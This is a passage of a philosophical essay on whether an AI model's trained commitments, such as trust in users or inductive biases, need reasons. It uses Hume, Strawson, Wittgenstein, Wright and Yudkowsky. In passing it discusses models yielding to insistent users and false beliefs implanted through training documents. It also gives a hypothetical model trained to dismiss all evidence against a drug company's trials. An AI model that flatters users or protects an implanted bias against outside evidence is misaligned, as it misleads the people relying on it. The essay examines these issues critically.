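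Hume is much harder on the belief in physical objects, at least in the *Treatise*. He thinks people ordinarily mistake the images in their minds for the objects, and suppose that these images go on existing when nobody perceives them. He thinks this opinion is false, though almost irresistible. He begins the discussion expecting to recommend faith in the senses and ends it inclined to have none, and says that only "Carelessness and in-attention" can remedy this doubt. Millican finds something closer to Strawson's view in the later *Enquiry*. But if an inescapable belief can be false, the fact that nobody can help holding it is a poor defence.

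Being natural doesn't exempt a commitment from needing reasons either. In *Of the modern philosophy*, another section of the *Treatise*, Hume distinguishes principles of the imagination that are "permanent, irresistable, and universal" from others that are "changeable, weak, and irregular". Hume says that a man who hears a voice in the dark and concludes that somebody is near reasons well and naturally, though only custom leads him to that conclusion. A man who fears ghosts in the dark also reasons naturally, but only in the sense that an illness is natural.

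Hume accepts the inference from hearing a voice to someone being there, because all thought and action depend on inferences like it. He considers the fear of ghosts avoidable and useless, and thinks better principles can easily overcome it. By this standard, a model's tendency to give way to insistent users looks more like the fear of ghosts. The tendency varies between models, a single instruction can weaken it, and the model can do arithmetic without it.

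### A choice that people never had

Strawson was writing about people, so applying his argument to models means extrapolating somewhat. But his conclusion depends on commitments being inescapable, and developers have changed models' characters and replaced their beliefs about oven temperatures. His argument doesn't seem to apply to commitments like these. Whether a model should believe what its users tell it is a serious question even by Strawson's strict standard, because a developer who finds no good answer can train the model to trust users less.

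Strawson came close to considering this situation in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), where he defended the practice of praising and blaming people. He thought it useless to ask whether it would be rational to give the practice up, because we can't. But Fogelman notes that Strawson also argued that if we somehow had such a "godlike choice", we could make it rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life.

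Developers have a small version of that choice whenever they train an assistant's character, so by Strawson's own account they need reasons for the character they choose. These reasons would be practical, such as whether an assistant that corrects its users does them more good than one that flatters them. Developers wouldn't have to refute the sceptic to have such reasons.

The argument still holds in part, since every successful learner needs some inductive bias. Developers can choose between biases, so it makes sense to ask them why a network should prefer simple rules to complicated ones, but asking why it should have any preference at all is much closer to what Strawson called idle.

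A defender of Strawson might reply that a commitment can be inescapable for the model even if a developer can change it, because the model can't alter its own weights by thinking. If a surgeon could remove a patient's belief in physical objects, the patient still wouldn't owe anyone a reason for holding it. This suggests that whether asking for a reason is idle depends on who has to answer. A model may have no use for a reason to expect cups to stay where people put them, but its developer could use one when deciding whether to change that expectation.

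This reply applies only to commitments that a model can't drop in conversation. Sokol and colleagues talked models out of their belief about the shape of the earth without changing their weights, so that belief wasn't inescapable even for the model. A model can also take part in its own training, as Claude did in Anthropic's early character training when it wrote and ranked the replies used to train it. Asking a model in that position for its reasons could affect what it later takes for granted.

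### Conversion

People can also lose commitments that once seemed beyond question. In §92 of *On Certainty* (1969), Wittgenstein imagines a king who has grown up believing that the world began with him. Moore might not be able to prove the king wrong, since any records he produced would count as evidence only for someone who already believed in an earlier past. Moore might still convert the king, who would then see the world differently. Wittgenstein adds that a view's simplicity or symmetry sometimes wins people over.

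In §262, Wittgenstein imagines a man who was taught that the earth is fifty years old. We could try to give him our picture of the world, but Wittgenstein calls this a kind of persuasion. He makes the same point in §612, using missionaries as an example: "At the end of reasons comes persuasion."

If the king can lose his hinge commitment, it can't be exempt from needing reasons because it is inescapable. For Wittgenstein, hinges lack grounds because they help determine what counts as a ground. A commitment could do the same in a model and still be open to editing. This defends editable commitments better than Strawson's argument does, but the drawback is that it exempts both the king's and Moore's beliefs about the age of the world from needing reasons.

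Training also differs from conversion. To be converted, the king has to see some merit in the new view, whereas Slocum and colleagues implanted plausible false claims using documents that openly labelled those claims false. Training is closer to the king's upbringing, since a child doesn't weigh most of what it absorbs. But developers can train several copies of a model in different ways and keep the one they like best, which parents can't do with a child, so developers bear more responsibility for the result.

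### Trust as a right

Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, defends ungrounded trust with an argument that doesn't depend on whether anyone can change that trust. He imagines counting the books on a shelf in his office and getting 26. The result is only as reliable as his eyesight and memory, and it assumes that no books came into or went out of existence while he counted. He has checked none of this. He could have his eyes tested, but then he would be relying on the optician's equipment and on his memory of the results. If he had to justify every presupposition before counting, he would never be able to start.

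Wright concludes that responsible inquiry can't require us to justify everything we presuppose, and that we have what he calls an entitlement to some of our presuppositions. A presupposition of an inquiry is something we couldn't doubt without also doubting whether the inquiry was any good. We may trust it if there is no evidence against it, the inquiry is unavoidable or sufficiently valuable to us, and trying to justify the presupposition would start an endless series of checks, each relying on something no more secure.

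The most general hinges, such as that the earth has existed for many years, don't quite meet these conditions, because we have no idea how to begin a series of checks on them. Wright hopes to extend entitlement to them anyway, because a thinker who gave them all up could not make plans or conceive of anything beyond immediate awareness. This state is close to Santayana's solipsism of the present moment.

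Entitlement fits a model's trust in its own record and inferences fairly well. Suppose an agent goes through a folder and reports that 26 invoices are unpaid. It relies on its list of the invoices it has opened and on its ability to add, and any check would use similar abilities. It is entitled to trust them until it finds evidence against them, such as an invoice listed twice. Claude Mythos 5 was not entitled to assume that its surroundings were simulated, because it had strong evidence that they were real.

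Most of a trained character falls outside Wright's account. A tutor can doubt that sarcasm is a good way to teach without doubting the sums, so doing the sums doesn't presuppose that sarcasm works. Justifying a trait also doesn't usually start an endless series of checks. A developer can say that an assistant should refuse to explain how to make nerve agents because they kill people. When ordinary reasons like this are available, nobody needs an entitlement to hold the commitment without them.

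Some traits are more like faculties, though. A model can't investigate whether it weighs evidence fairly without weighing evidence. Trust in a user's word also resembles trust in memory, because checking one person's report often means relying on someone else's. If a user says a flight lands at nine, an assistant may therefore plan around that time until it sees a ticket showing eleven.

### Whether entitlement permits too much

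Wright worries that his account may be "implausibly permissive" and allow belief in God as well as in the external world. He also wonders whether it would leave any grounds for choosing between believing in other minds and believing that one's own is the only one.

Suppose a drug company deliberately trains a model to judge all medical evidence by how well it agrees with the company's own trials. Every inquiry the model makes about drugs then presupposes that those trials are sound, including any attempt to check them. When an outside study disagrees, the model concludes that the study is faulty, so it never finds anything that counts against its presupposition. It would be strange if the company could give the model a right to trust the trials just by training it thoroughly enough.

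Wright could reply that the outside studies are evidence whether or not the model recognises them. He could add that medicine doesn't need this presupposition, since other researchers manage without it. Both replies seem fair, but they depend on judgements that the model has been trained not to make, so someone else would have to tell it that its trust was misplaced.

A more general objection concerns risk. Wright accepts that being entitled to a claim isn't directly connected to how likely it is to be true. But if there are 26 physical books on the shelf, there are physical objects, so the claim about the books can't be more probable than the claim that physical objects exist. If nothing makes it likely that there are physical objects, it is hard to see how counting could make it likely that there are 26 books.

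Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, examine this apparent spread of risk from foundations to ordinary beliefs. *Problems for Wright's Entitlement Theory* (2021) argues that in important cases, trust without evidence can't secure evidential justification for ordinary beliefs. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises nearly the opposite problem, that entitlement makes justification too easy to get. Someone who merely trusts that there are physical objects could count some books, deduce that physical objects exist, and seem to have turned the trust into a justified belief.

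### Examining a mind with itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gives a different answer in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He agrees that the same evidence supports different predictions under different starting assumptions, as in the oatmeal example.

Yudkowsky, however, thinks every starting point should be examined. He judges whether to trust his brain much as he would judge anything else, by looking at how well it works and what shaped it. Natural selection gives him specific reasons for doubt, since brains didn't evolve to do mathematics, but it also explains how they could come to be right about many things. He has to use his own brain to reach these conclusions because he has nothing else to reason with.

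Yudkowsky admits that this reasoning goes in a loop. To show how it differs from an ordinary circular argument, he imagines a sheet of paper which states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but there is no plausible explanation of how its contents came to match the helium. For brains, evolution provides that explanation. A thoroughly confused mind might still approve of itself, and he doesn't claim to have an argument that would persuade every possible mind. But he points out that some religious people begin to doubt while still reasoning as believers, for instance when they notice that their prayers go unanswered.

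A model could examine the origins of its own commitments in the same way. Many of the people whose writing it learned from have used a kettle, so its expectations about kettles are probably sound. RLHF rewarded answers that raters liked, so the model has reason to be suspicious when it agrees with a user. Knowing what caused a commitment can therefore give the model a reason to keep it or to check it.

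Such an examination can fail when training has also shaped the model doing the examining. Reasoning for longer didn't reliably free models from the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues had implanted. The drug company's model would probably approve of its own standard of evidence. A model therefore needs to consult evidence that the same training didn't shape, such as an outside study or a reading from a real oven. If it finds a fault that it can't correct by reasoning, it can report it to a developer, who can change the weights.
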